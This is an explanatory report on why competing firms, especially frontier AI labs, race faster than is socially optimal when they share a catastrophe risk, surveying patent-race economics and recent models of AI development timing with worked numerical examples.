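# Why competing developers move faster than is socially optimal when they share a catastrophic risk

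## What a technology race with a shared catastrophe risk is

In a technology race with a shared catastrophe risk, several firms compete to be first with a valuable technology, and faster work by any one of them raises the chance of a disaster that hits them all. Economists who model such races usually find that each firm moves faster than is best for society as a whole, even when every firm understands the danger. Most of the formal work concerns advanced AI and dates from 2025 and 2026. It builds on an older economics of patent races and a few earlier models of AI races, such as the one Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2016.

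*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes three AI labs that each decide what share of their computing power to put into making their models more capable. One lab will win commercial leadership, and a lab improves its odds by arriving earlier than the others. A catastrophe that starts at any of the three wipes out all three. Under Gan's illustrative numbers, the racing labs get through the dangerous stretch of development in 18 months. They would take 69 months under a single rule that bound all three and was chosen to maximise their combined payoff.

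A few terms recur. A firm's *speed* is how fast it advances the technology, or the share of its resources that it puts into advancing it. The *prize* is what a firm gains by arriving first, beyond what it would have as a surviving loser. *Hazard* is the rate at which the catastrophe occurs, given that it has not yet occurred. Hazard adds up over time: a hazard of 1 percent a month, to take Gan's example, comes to a cumulative hazard of 0.12 after a year and a probability of catastrophe of about 11 percent. (The probability is 1 − e^(−0.12), a little under 12 percent because the catastrophe can happen only once.)

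An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on others and that the person choosing has no reason to consider, like smoke from a factory chimney. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each firm, at which no firm gains by changing its own choice while its rivals keep theirs. An equilibrium can be bad for every firm in it. Economists measure how bad by comparing it with the choice of a hypothetical *social planner*, who sets every firm's speed at once to maximise total welfare. Gan's common rule is a narrower, joint-profit benchmark. It includes the payoffs to the three labs but excludes the effects on their customers and on anyone without a stake in a lab who would suffer in the catastrophe.

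### Patent races without a catastrophe

The idea that competitors can research too fast is older than the worry about AI. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modelled a number of identical firms competing for one innovation. Each firm pays for its research at the start, and the spending buys a constant chance, per unit of time, of making the discovery. The first firm to succeed takes the whole reward and the others get nothing. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, studied a very similar race. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, restated these models in a common notation, in which a firm picks its discovery rate directly and pays whatever that rate costs. (Vickers calls this the firm's "hazard rate", which has nothing to do with disasters.)

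Take two firms. One has discovery rate x, its rival has discovery rate y, the prize is worth V on the day a firm wins it, and both firms discount the future at rate r. The probability that neither firm has succeeded by time t is e^(−(x+y)t). The first firm then wins at rate x, and a prize won at time t is worth Ve^(−rt) today. Adding this up over all future dates gives the firm an expected prize of

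xV / (r + x + y),

from which it subtracts its research cost c(x). The rival's rate y is in the denominator, so each firm's speed lowers the other's expected prize, and neither has a reason to count that loss.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Let the prize be 100 million dollars, the discount rate 10 percent a year, and the research cost 100 million dollars times x². A discovery rate of 0.20 a year, which means an average wait of five years for a firm working alone, then costs 4 million. A rate of 0.35, with an average wait of just under three years, costs 12.25 million. One firm's expected payoff, in millions of dollars, is:

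| | Rival at 0.20 | Rival at 0.35 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm at 0.20 | 36.0 | 26.8 |
| Firm at 0.35 | 41.6 | 31.5 |

Each firm has a higher expected payoff at a speed of 0.35 than at 0.20, whatever its rival does. So both choose 0.35, and each expects 31.5 million, when both could have expected 36 million at 0.20. If the firms can pick any speed, the equilibrium is almost the same, at 0.351, and 0.20 is exactly the speed that maximises their combined payoff. At 0.35, the discovery comes after 17 months on average instead of 30. But the firms' combined expected prize rises only from 80 million to 87.5 million, while their research spending rises from 8 million to 24.5 million.

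The extra speed arises because each firm can gain at its rival's expense. If both firms start at a rate of 0.20 and one raises its rate by 0.01, its expected prize rises by about 1.2 million and its costs by about 0.4 million, for a net gain of 0.8 million. Only 0.4 million of the extra 1.2 million is new value, which comes from having the discovery earlier, and it just covers the extra cost. The other 0.8 million is the rival's loss. Economists call this *business stealing*: a gain from speed that only transfers part of the expected prize from one firm to another.

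Loury's general result has the same structure for any fixed number of firms above one. In choosing the best speed, the planner takes into account how one firm's research affects the other firms' profits, which the individual firm ignores. That effect is negative, so the planner always chooses a lower speed. *Distributional Competition* (2026) contains a more flexible version in which firms choose whole probability distributions over breakthrough dates, and the gap between the firms' choice and the planner's has the same source. A firm values winning the full prize, while the planner values only how much earlier the discovery comes than it would have come from rivals.

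The more patient the firms are, the larger the share of a firm's gain that is taken from its rival. In the example, two thirds of what the faster firm adds to its expected prize comes from its rival. If the discount rate were 1 percent instead of 10, with the rival's discovery rate still at 0.20, the fraction would be about 95 percent, because making the discovery earlier would add very little value. For very patient firms, according to *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018), the patent race is strategically equivalent to a Tullock contest. This is a standard model of lobbying and similar contests, in which a contestant's chance of winning depends on its share of total effort, and effort does not increase the prize.

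This all assumes that the prize equals the full value of the invention to society. Inventors often capture less than that, which weakens their incentive to move fast and can leave private research too slow.

### Why entry stops at zero profit

The number of firms in the example was fixed at two. If anyone may join the race, each new firm lowers the expected profit of those already in it, and firms keep entering until expected profit falls to zero. This is called the zero-profit entry condition.

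With the cost function above, each firm's profit shrinks as more firms join but never reaches zero, so firms keep entering. Loury obtained a finite number of firms by assuming that very small research programmes are inefficient. A fixed cost also limits entry. Suppose each firm must first spend 10 million dollars on a laboratory. With five firms in the race, each expects a profit of about 1.1 million. If a sixth entered, each would expect to lose about 1 million, so it stays out. Together, the five firms expect a profit of roughly 5 million from a prize of 100 million, whereas a planner would build a single laboratory and expect a profit of 56 million.

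Each of those five firms works more slowly than the two did, at a rate of about 0.28 instead of 0.35, although their total effort is nearly twice as high. Loury found the same pattern in general, but it depends on when firms pay. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, replaced the single up-front payment with a fixed cost plus a running cost that continues until somebody succeeds. More rivals then make each firm speed up, because a crowded race ends sooner and a firm that commits to a higher rate of spending expects to pay it for less time. Vickers warned against treating the two results as direct opposites, since Loury's is about a lump sum and Lee and Wilde's is about a flow, and a firm's expected total spending can fall in Lee and Wilde's model too. Loury's conclusions that firms overinvest and that too many of them enter still hold in that model.

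The case for too much research is weaker than Loury's result alone suggests. Dasgupta and Stiglitz concluded only that competition might push innovation past the social optimum. As Vickers explains, they assumed that each firm ignores its own effect on the industry's total effort. Under that assumption, each laboratory works at the efficient rate, but the market may have more or fewer laboratories than a social planner would choose.

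*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* points out that no firm can ever pull ahead in these models, because a firm's chance of discovery depends on its current spending and not on what it has already learned. Some recent work on AI drops this simplification and tracks each firm's accumulated capability.

### What a shared catastrophe adds

In a patent race, the worst outcome for a firm is that it pays for research and loses the race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) identifies the risk of disaster as what separates its model from the older literature on patent races. In its model, research itself creates a hazard that both firms share.

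This creates another loss that a firm has no reason to count. Suppose three labs each have a stake worth 50 billion dollars, and one of them speeds up in a way that adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that ends all three. Each stake loses half a billion in expected value. The lab that sped up counts its own half billion and ignores the other labs' combined billion, which is the *hazard externality*. In Gan's model, with N equal labs, each lab counts one Nth of the hazard that its own speed adds. This sum leaves out customers and bystanders, so if the catastrophe would reach beyond the industry, the ignored loss is larger, perhaps enormously so.

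Business stealing also occurs in a race with a shared catastrophe risk, and it does more damage there than in an ordinary patent race. In a patent race, firms waste money competing for the prize. If speed also creates hazard, the same competition raises the chance that nobody gets the prize. Labs would ignore the harm their speed does to one another even if they had no prize to compete for, so this is a separate problem from business stealing. A single lab that owned the whole industry would have neither problem, but it could still be careless about the public.

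The other change is that a firm that quits still bears some of the risk. Firms stop entering a patent race when the expected profit falls to zero, because a firm that stays out loses nothing. If two firms each have an existing business worth 50 million dollars, a firm that drops out of Loury's race still has its 50 million. But if the rival carries on alone and its work has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster that ends both firms, the firm that drops out has an expected 40 million. It has given up its chance at the prize but kept much of the risk. A firm may therefore stay in a race that it expects to lose money on, because quitting could leave it with a larger expected loss.

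How much one firm can reduce the risk by stopping or slowing down depends on where the hazard comes from. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that the hazard depends only on the most advanced technology. Their two firms advance at the same pace until each stops for good, and the danger lasts until both have stopped. If the firms are level and only one stops, the hazard at each later moment while the other continues is the same as if both were still racing. In Gan's model, every lab's development adds to the hazard, so a lab that slows down reduces it.

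It also matters whether the danger comes from advancing the technology or from having it. In *Racing to Ruin*, the risk ends once both firms stop advancing it, even though they keep using what they have built. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the hazard depends on how far the leading firm's capability exceeds a steadily improving safety standard, so a pause leaves the firms exposed until safety catches up. Gan includes both kinds of danger.

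### Questions to settle for a given race

Anyone who wants to know whether a particular race runs too fast, and what to do about it, has to work through roughly these questions:

1. What speed would a social planner choose? Slower is not automatically safer. In Gan's calibration, if safety knowledge did not grow during the extra months, delay would only lengthen the exposure.
2. What speed will the competing firms choose, and how much of the gap comes from business stealing and how much from the hazard externality?
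3. Do the firms capture so little of the technology's benefit that they are too slow instead?
4. How do each firm's speed and the total risk change as the number of firms grows?
5. At what point does every firm expect to lose from the race, and why would it stay in?
6. Can firms hold one another back just by watching what the others do?
7. How large is the gap, and do people (including the AI executives who say they would slow down if their rivals did) behave as the models predict?
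8. Which remedies would slow the race?

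## Finding the speed a social planner would choose

A social planner who slows down a dangerous technology gains time for safety research, but people wait longer for the benefits, and the systems already in use have more time to cause a disaster. The planner chooses the speed at which the gain from another month of delay equals the loss.

### Hazard from having a capability and hazard from advancing it

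Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calls the danger of having a technology *state hazard* and the danger of advancing it *step hazard*, a distinction that goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. State hazard adds up month by month while a system is in use. Step hazard adds up with each unit of capability gained, because nobody yet knows the properties of the stronger system. Safety knowledge lowers both in the same proportion:

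hazard per month = (state hazard + step hazard per unit of capability × speed) × e^(−S),

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard.

Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months. If safety knowledge doesn't improve, the total step hazard stays the same and the total state hazard grows. Suppose a technology must advance through ten levels, each step adds 1 percent to cumulative hazard, and each month at any level adds 0.2 percent. The cumulative hazard is 12 percent at one level a month and 16 percent at one level every three months. If safety research reduces all hazards at a rate of 5 percent a month, the totals fall to 9.7 percent at the faster pace and 8.8 percent at the slower one, so slowing down is now safer.

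### The value of a month

The *value of a month* is the reduction in cumulative hazard from arriving one month later. It is easiest to calculate for a pause at the start of what Gan calls the takeoff period, which runs from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, or a cumulative hazard of 1.386. The 18 months and the 75 percent are judgments that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

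1. A month of safety research at the usual rate adds 0.086 to the stock of knowledge, which removes about 8.3 percent of all later hazard. The marginal saving is 0.086 × 1.386, or about 0.119.
2. During the pause there is no step hazard, but the existing system stays in use. Its state hazard is 0.00235 a month.
3. The value of the month is the difference, about 0.117.

Each further month removes less hazard than the one before, because less remains. Twelve months reduce the hazard by 0.875 in total, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. The 40 percent is an input to the model, because Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause would match the AI Futures Project's guess about a regime that caps each company's estimated risk. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard.

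The calculation is similar for a lab that slows down without stopping. In Gan's race model, when labs put half their computing power into capability research, the extra knowledge gained by arriving a month later is worth about 10.8 percent, and the longer exposure subtracts about 2.6 percent. This leaves a net value of about 8.3 percent for the month, allowing for rounding.

How long should the planner keep delaying? Suppose that a catastrophe destroys everything the planner cares about, and that the planner discounts the future at rate r. A month's delay then reduces the present value of success by a fraction r, and raises the chance of surviving to enjoy it by a fraction equal to the value of a month, V. Delay is worthwhile as long as V is greater than r, and the planner stops where

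V = r.

Gan sets r at 0.25 percent a month, or 3 percent a year.

A simpler decision with invented numbers illustrates the rule. A planner has to choose when to launch a finished system. Launching it today would carry a cumulative hazard of 0.5, which is a 39 percent chance of catastrophe. Safety research lowers this hazard at a rate of 5 percent a month, while the older systems already in use add a constant hazard of 0.2 percent a month.

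| Months waited | Hazard of launching | Value of another month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.500 | 2.30% |
| 12 | 0.274 | 1.17% |
| 24 | 0.151 | 0.55% |
| 34 | 0.091 | 0.26% |
| 48 | 0.045 | 0.03% |
| 60 | 0.025 | −0.08% |

With a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, the planner launches after about 34 months. Waiting longer would keep making the world safer until month 50, but not by enough to justify postponing the benefits, and waiting past month 50 would make the world more dangerous.

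In Gan's model, some delay would be justified even if the danger were much lower. If full speed carried a 25 percent probability of catastrophe instead of 75, a month of delay at that speed would be worth 1.7 percent. At a 5 percent probability, it would be worth 0.31 percent, which is slightly above the discount rate.

More productive safety research can justify moving faster, because it leaves less hazard for delay to remove. When Gan assumes that safety research is 25 percent more productive, the rule that maximises the labs' combined payoff raises the share of computing power spent on capability research from 0.06 to 0.22 percent, and the probability of catastrophe still falls from 5.8 to 4.9 percent.

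### When delay raises the risk

Delay raises the risk if safety research achieves nothing. In Gan's scenario, limiting capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power lengthens the takeoff period from 18 to 30 months. If safety research achieved nothing, the delay would add 5.4 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe.

A pause can also come too late. By the last months of a full-speed takeoff, the current system is already very dangerous, and safety research has little future hazard left to reduce. If safety research continues at its usual rate, a pause lowers the risk if it starts before month 15.9 and raises the risk if it starts later. Moving the idle research computing power into safety work delays that turning point only to month 16.7.

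These calculations assume that a lab resumes at the pace it would have had without the pause. But its computing power may keep growing while it waits, letting it get through the later, more dangerous stages faster. In Gan's scenario, this means that a year's pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 points even if safety research is useless. The result depends on step hazard rising only in proportion to speed. If sudden jumps are more dangerous than that, the faster catch-up could cancel the gain, which is the concern about a "compute overhang" after a pause.

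A planner must choose when to pause as well as how long to pause. Researchers may learn more from stronger systems than from weak ones, which favours waiting. Gan tested this by assuming that safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff period. With that change alone, the best time for a 12-month pause was still the start. The best time moved substantially, to month 9.2, only when half of the early knowledge also became useless for later systems. Pausing then would lower the probability of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for pausing immediately.

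### Jones on growth against extinction

So far the benefit of speed has been a fixed prize that loses value with time. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) models it as faster economic growth instead. A planner chooses how many years to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant annual risk of extinction, with the goal of maximising total expected utility. According to Bostrom's (2026) summary in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best running time is very sensitive to how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

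Economists measure how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as a person's consumption rises with the curvature of utility, often written γ. Doubling consumption halves that value if γ is 1 and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2.

To illustrate with numbers that are not Jones's, suppose AI adds 8 percent to consumption each year and carries a 1 percent annual risk of extinction, and people initially value a year of life at five times a year's consumption. Another year of AI is worth the risk until that multiple reaches eight, because 1 percent of eight years' consumption equals the year's growth. This takes about 37 years if γ is 1, with a cumulative extinction risk of 31 percent, and five years if γ is 2, with a risk of 5 percent. The multiple rises because richer people have more to lose and benefit less from further growth, and it rises faster when γ is higher.

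The planner in this example gains only consumption. If AI also cures diseases, the planner weighs lives saved against lives risked, and Jones found that this greatly increases the cumulative risk worth accepting.

### Trammell and Aschenbrenner on speed and cumulative risk

Stopping AI may not make the world safe. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) starts from a world in which dangerous technologies already exist. In its simplest model, the hazard depends only on the level of technology, as with Gan's state hazard, so each level adds to cumulative hazard its own hazard rate multiplied by the time spent there. A level with a hazard of 0.1 percent a year adds 1 percent if it lasts ten years and 0.5 percent if it lasts five. Staying at that level forever makes a catastrophe certain eventually.

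Faster progress therefore reduces cumulative risk if technology eventually becomes safe. If it never does, the catastrophe happens at any speed.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner model a planner who can give up some consumption to reduce the hazard, and who chooses how much to give up to maximise discounted expected utility. The planner spends little on safety while society is poor and a lot once it is rich, so the hazard rises and then falls. They call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve in environmental economics. Long-run survival is possible in this model only if γ is greater than 1. Otherwise the desire for more consumption stays too strong for the hazard to fall fast enough.

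In their simulation, γ is 1.5, the present hazard is about 0.1 percent a year, and humanity has a 65 percent chance of surviving in the long run. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

This seems to contradict Gan's conclusion because the two models rest on different assumptions about what makes a technology safer. In Gan's model, safety knowledge takes months of research, and advancing capability faster leaves less time for it. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, safety improves with technology and wealth, so acceleration brings it sooner. Their argument covers an acceleration of technology as a whole, and they give a counterexample in which only dangerous technology speeds up. Suppose dangerous technology grows with the square root of time, while protective measures improve on a fixed schedule that reduces the hazard in proportion to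 the square of time. With suitable units, cumulative hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If the dangerous technology instead grows faster than in proportion to time and the protective measures stay on the same schedule, the chance of survival drops to zero. An AI race in which capability research outpaces safety research looks more like the counterexample than the main model.

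Step hazard, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call transition risk, also weakens the case for speed. Going faster doesn't change the total risk if each new technology carries a fixed risk whenever it arrives, but it adds to the risk if several technologies arriving at once are more dangerous than the same ones in sequence. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high".

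The optimistic half of the argument also depends on somebody choosing the safety policy well. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which compares scenarios of AI-driven growth and extinction, notes that without coordination, society might not make the safety investments behind the Kuznets curve. Racing firms lack that coordination, so the model is better evidence about what a planner could achieve than about what happens when firms speed up.

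### Acemoglu and Lensman on learning before adopting

These planners all know how dangerous the technology is, but the planner in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) does not. That planner weighs the extra output from a new technology against the damage it might do, and decides how many sectors of the economy should use it while evidence about the danger comes in.

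Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 20 percent chance that a technology is dangerous. If it is, a disaster will reveal this at a rate of 50 percent a year, whether or not any particular sector has adopted the technology. A sector where the disaster would cost five years of benefits should adopt at once, since its expected damage each year is only half its yearly benefits. A sector where it would cost 20 years of benefits should wait. After about 20 months without a disaster, the chance that the technology is dangerous has fallen to 10 percent, and that sector can adopt it. A sector where the disaster would cost 100 years of benefits should wait about five years.

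Acemoglu and Lensman find that it is best to adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later. They also find that if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster technological growth calls for slower adoption, because more is at stake while the danger is still unknown.

If a catastrophe would leave nobody to learn from it, gradual adoption helps only if tests or smaller accidents give a warning first, and if people can get that warning without using the technology everywhere. Gradual adoption also doesn't require slow development. A planner could let labs advance quickly and still keep the results out of hospitals and power grids.

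### Bostrom on the interests of people alive today

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. The objective is *person-affecting*: it counts the interests of people who already exist and leaves out those who might be born later. On average these people have about 40 years left to live. Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. In a choice between launching now and never launching, launching gives people more expected years of life as long as

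(1 − probability of catastrophe) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds up to a probability of about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

The high threshold says only that launching now beats never launching. When the planner can wait, the cost of waiting is that about 2.5 percent of people die each year without benefiting, and the gain is whatever safety research achieves in the meantime. Suppose a launch today would carry a 20 percent risk. The best wait depends on how fast research reduces it:

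| Reduction in risk per year | Best wait |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | none |
| 10% | 8 months |
| 50% | 2.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years |
| 99% | 9.5 months |

Waiting is pointless if safety improves slowly, and a long wait is unnecessary if it improves very fast. These waits are for a planner who values all future years of life equally. With a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the distant years that superintelligence might add count for less, and some of the waits are longer. If the starting risk is 50 percent and safety never improves, discounting changes the best choice from launching immediately to never launching.

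Bostrom's best-known recommendation, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", comes from a two-phase version of the model. Researchers make moderate progress on safety before the dangerous system exists, and much faster progress for about a year once they can study it. In one scenario, where the system is five years away and the starting risk is 20 percent, the best pause after the system is ready lasts about nine months. If the planner can also speed up development, the best launch date is often earlier than it would have been by default, even with a pause.

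Gan's tests somewhat weaken the case for hurrying and then pausing, which relies on safety research becoming much more productive at the end and on development being fairly safe until then. In Gan's scenario, the danger rises steeply during development, and even tripling research productivity did not make a late pause better than an early one. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, for instance by driving development underground, and doesn't present the optimal dates as policy recommendations.

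### What changes when future generations count

Bostrom set aside the *impersonal* view, which also counts everyone who might live in the future and can drastically change the speed the planner would choose. The deaths of people now alive are a reason to hurry, but they are tiny compared with what a catastrophe would destroy if humanity could otherwise last for a very long time. The main reason to hurry is then the chance that something else destroys humanity first.

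The same kind of calculation shows the effect. The starting risk is still 20 percent, and safety research reduces it by 10 percent a year, but the planner now maximises the chance that humanity survives and gives no weight to how soon the benefits arrive.

| What the planner maximises | Best wait | Risk at launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected years of life of people alive today | 8 months | 19% |
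| Humanity's survival, with other extinction risks of 1% a year | 8 years | 9% |
| Humanity's survival, with other extinction risks of 0.1% a year | 29 years | 0.9% |

The first row is Bostrom's model, and the other two apply a rule that Bostrom credits to Damon Binder (2021). Under this rule, the planner waits until the gain from another year of safety research has fallen to the background risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 0.1 percent as the present-day hazard. A planner who cares about future generations may therefore want to wait decades, but the wait is much shorter if the world without superintelligence is dangerous enough. Diminishing returns to safety research, which this calculation ignores, would also shorten it.

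The person-affecting models provide similar evidence. Much of Bostrom's case for haste comes from present death rates, so a planner who gives those deaths less weight has less reason to hurry. In some tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, ordinary medicine is assumed to cut the death rate before launch to 1 in 1,400 a year. In a scenario with an 80 percent starting risk, the best pause then grows from 6.3 years to 18, and halving the discount rate to 1.5 percent as well extends it to 34.

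Which people should count is an ethical question that none of this settles. Economists often answer it implicitly when they choose a discount rate. Among people alive today, the best launch date is earlier for the old and the sick than for the young and healthy.

### The joint-profit benchmark and the social optimum

Many race models avoid the question by using the joint-profit benchmark, which counts only the firms. If the combined prize and surviving businesses are worth J on arrival at date T, and cumulative hazard is H, then the firms together expect

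e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × J.

The size of J doesn't affect the stopping rule, because the losses from delay and catastrophe are both proportional to J. Adding customers doesn't affect the rule either, provided their benefits start on arrival and a catastrophe would wipe them out.

The answer does change if the catastrophe would take away something people already have. Suppose bystanders' lives and property are worth W, and they keep these whether or not the technology arrives. A month's delay then protects both J and W but postpones only J. If W is nine times the present value of J, the planner should keep delaying until the value of a month falls to 0.025 percent, a tenth of the firms' threshold. In the earlier launch example, this lengthens the wait from 34 months to 48.

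Other outsiders give the planner reasons to go faster. If 2.5 percent of the people who would benefit die each year while they wait, the loss from delay nearly doubles, from 0.25 to about 0.46 percent a month, and the planner launches after 27 months. A slowdown may also deprive customers of services whose value firms' profits don't fully reflect. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) points out that finishing development can free a great deal of computing power for customers, so they lose a lot when it is delayed.

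Gan's benchmark also requires every lab to choose the same constant speed and fixes safety research at 5 percent of computing power. A real planner could raise the safety share, vary the speed over time, or close some of the labs.

Firms that race faster than the joint-profit speed lower their own combined payoff, regardless of how their speed affects everyone else. To conclude that they are also exceeding the planner's speed, one has to show that the added risk from going faster harms everyone else at least as much as getting the benefits sooner helps them.

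## Finding the speed competing firms choose

Competing firms settle at the Nash equilibrium speed, which depends on what each firm stands to gain and lose. The same gains and losses determine the speed that maximises the firms' combined payoff. Comparing the two speeds shows how much difference it makes that each firm ignores the effect of its speed on the others.

### A race small enough to solve by hand

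In a simple model made for this report, N firms compete to build a technology. Each picks a speed between 0 and 1 and keeps it. A firm with speed x finishes at a rate of x a year, so a firm working alone at a speed of 0.2 would need five years on average. The race ends when one firm finishes. If the winner's speed is x, then with probability x its technology causes a catastrophe in which every firm loses 1. Otherwise the winner receives a prize of 1 and the others get nothing. Every firm discounts the future at a rate r of 5 percent a year.

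Speed here means the share of a firm's resources spent on going faster, with the rest going to safety. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study a fuller model of that trade-off, in which firms race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. In their model too, a catastrophe is bad for every firm, "whether your firm did it or not", in the words of the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

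To get a firm's payoff, start with what can happen to it in each year that the race continues:

- It wins safely at a rate of x(1 − x), which is worth 1.
- It causes a catastrophe at a rate of x², which costs it 1.
- A rival with speed y causes a catastrophe at a rate of y², which also costs it 1.

As in the patent race, adding these up over all future dates means dividing by r plus the sum of the speeds. The firm's expected payoff is

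[x(1 − x) − sum of all firms' squared speeds] / (r + sum of all firms' speeds).

Lee and Wilde's payoff has the same form, with a running research cost in place of catastrophe losses. In this model, each firm bears the danger its rivals create as well as its own, whereas a firm in Lee and Wilde's race pays only its own costs.

One constant speed per firm is enough because, as in the early patent-race models, past research does not affect a firm's current chances of success. Doraszelski (2003) traces this property to the assumption that success times follow an exponential distribution.

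### Solving for the two speeds

Call the firm's own speed x and suppose that each rival has speed y. The top of the fraction is then x − 2x² − (N − 1)y², and the bottom is r + x + (N − 1)y. A little more speed changes the top at a rate of 1 − 4x and the bottom at a rate of 1. The fraction is largest when these changes stand in the same ratio as the top and bottom themselves, which means that

1 − 4x = u, or x = (1 − u)/4,

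where u is the firm's expected payoff. So the less a firm expects from the race, the faster it goes. A firm with good prospects has something to lose when the race ends, and by going faster it makes the race end sooner and more dangerously.

In a symmetric equilibrium every firm has the same speed, so y equals x and the condition becomes

(1 − 4x)(r + Nx) = x − (N + 1)x².

With r at 0.05, multiplying out gives

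0.05 + (N − 1.2)x − (3N − 1)x² = 0.

For the joint optimum, one person sets a common speed for all the firms. Their combined payoff is N[x − (N + 1)x²] / (r + Nx). The N + 1 is there because a catastrophe destroys the prize and also costs each of the N firms 1. The best common speed satisfies

[1 − 2(N + 1)x](r + Nx) = N[x − (N + 1)x²],

which simplifies to

0.05 − 0.1(N + 1)x − N(N + 1)x² = 0.

Each equation has one positive solution. Since some firm eventually finishes, and the winner's chance of causing a catastrophe equals its speed, the solution is also the probability of catastrophe.

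| Number of firms | Catastrophe probability, equilibrium | Catastrophe probability, joint optimum | Average wait, equilibrium | Average wait, joint optimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11.6% | 11.6% | 8.6 years | 8.6 years |
| 2 | 20.8% | 7.0% | 2.4 years | 7.2 years |
| 3 | 25.0% | 5.0% | 1.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 4 | 27.1% | 3.9% | 0.9 years | 6.4 years |

With three firms, a speed of 0.25 solves the equilibrium equation (0.05 + 0.45 − 0.50 = 0), and a speed of 0.05 solves the joint equation (0.05 − 0.02 − 0.03 = 0). Racing makes the catastrophe five times as likely and brings the technology forward by a little over five years.

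The jointly optimal speed for each firm falls as the number of firms grows, partly because a catastrophe then does more total harm while the prize stays the same. With more firms working, one of them also finishes fairly soon even if each moves slowly, so none of them has to hurry.

Why don't three firms simply stay at 0.05? If two of them do, the third does best at 0.166. If all three move to 0.166, each would rather be at 0.222, and from there the best reply rises to 0.241 and then 0.247. It stops rising at 0.25. (The firms in the model choose only once, so they go straight to 0.25. The intermediate steps just show why no lower common speed is stable.)

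### Why one firm alone shows no gap

With a single firm, both equations become

0.05 − 0.2x − 2x² = 0,

and the firm chooses the joint optimum because it *is* the industry. It has no rival whose prize it could take, and the whole loss from a catastrophe that the model counts falls on it. Its 11.6 percent risk is the price of not waiting longer for the prize.

A monopolist can still move too fast for society. Suppose bystanders would lose nine times as much as the firm in a catastrophe and gain nothing from a success. A planner who counted their losses as well as the firm's payoffs would choose a speed of 0.034, so the monopolist would take more than three times as much risk as the planner. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that firms count only their own lost profits from a catastrophe, and they note that firms would find restraint easier to sustain if they cared about losses to society.

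### What each firm leaves out

If one of the three firms at the joint optimum raises its speed from 0.050 to 0.051, its own expected payoff rises by about 0.30 percent of the prize. Each of its two rivals loses about 0.15 percent, so the industry gains nothing, as it must at the joint optimum. Each rival loses 0.12 percent of the prize because its expected prize is smaller, which is business stealing, and 0.03 percent because its expected catastrophe loss is larger, which is the hazard externality.

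At the equilibrium speed of 0.25, the same small increase in speed brings no net gain to the firm that makes it, but each rival suffers a loss worth about 0.06 percent of the prize. Slightly more than half of that loss comes from the added risk of catastrophe. As the race speeds up, the main harm to rivals therefore shifts from losing the prize to facing a greater risk of catastrophe.

If a catastrophe hurt only the firm that caused it, two firms would race at an equilibrium speed of 0.180, twice the joint optimum of 0.090. When a catastrophe hits both firms, the equilibrium rises to 0.208 and the joint optimum falls to 0.070, so the firms race at about three times the joint optimum. The joint optimum falls because each catastrophe does twice the damage. The equilibrium rises because each firm's prospects are worse when its rival can ruin it, and firms with worse prospects go faster.

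The factor of two without sharing is similar to the excess in an ordinary patent race. *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (Doraszelski 2008) gives an example with two firms, the same 5 percent discount rate and no catastrophe, where research costs limit the firms' effort. Each firm chooses an effort of 0.167, about twice the 0.085 that would maximize their combined payoff, and that payoff falls about 12 percent below its maximum. The match between the two ratios is partly coincidence, but business stealing causes the excess speed in both races.

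Doraszelski also proves that firms in a race of that kind do too much research exactly when staying in the race is worth more to a firm than losing it. A firm that loses the catastrophe race gets 0 if the winner's technology is safe and −1 if it is not, so staying in is worth more than losing for any number of firms. If losers could profit by copying the winner, losing might be worth more than staying in.

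*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* contains an independent example of the hazard externality. In the two-player model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a planner decides when to deploy AGI and counts the loss from ruin twice, because both players bear it. If deployment costs I, succeeds safely with probability s, and otherwise costs each player D, then the planner deploys only when the value of success exceeds

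[I + 2(1 − s)D] / s.

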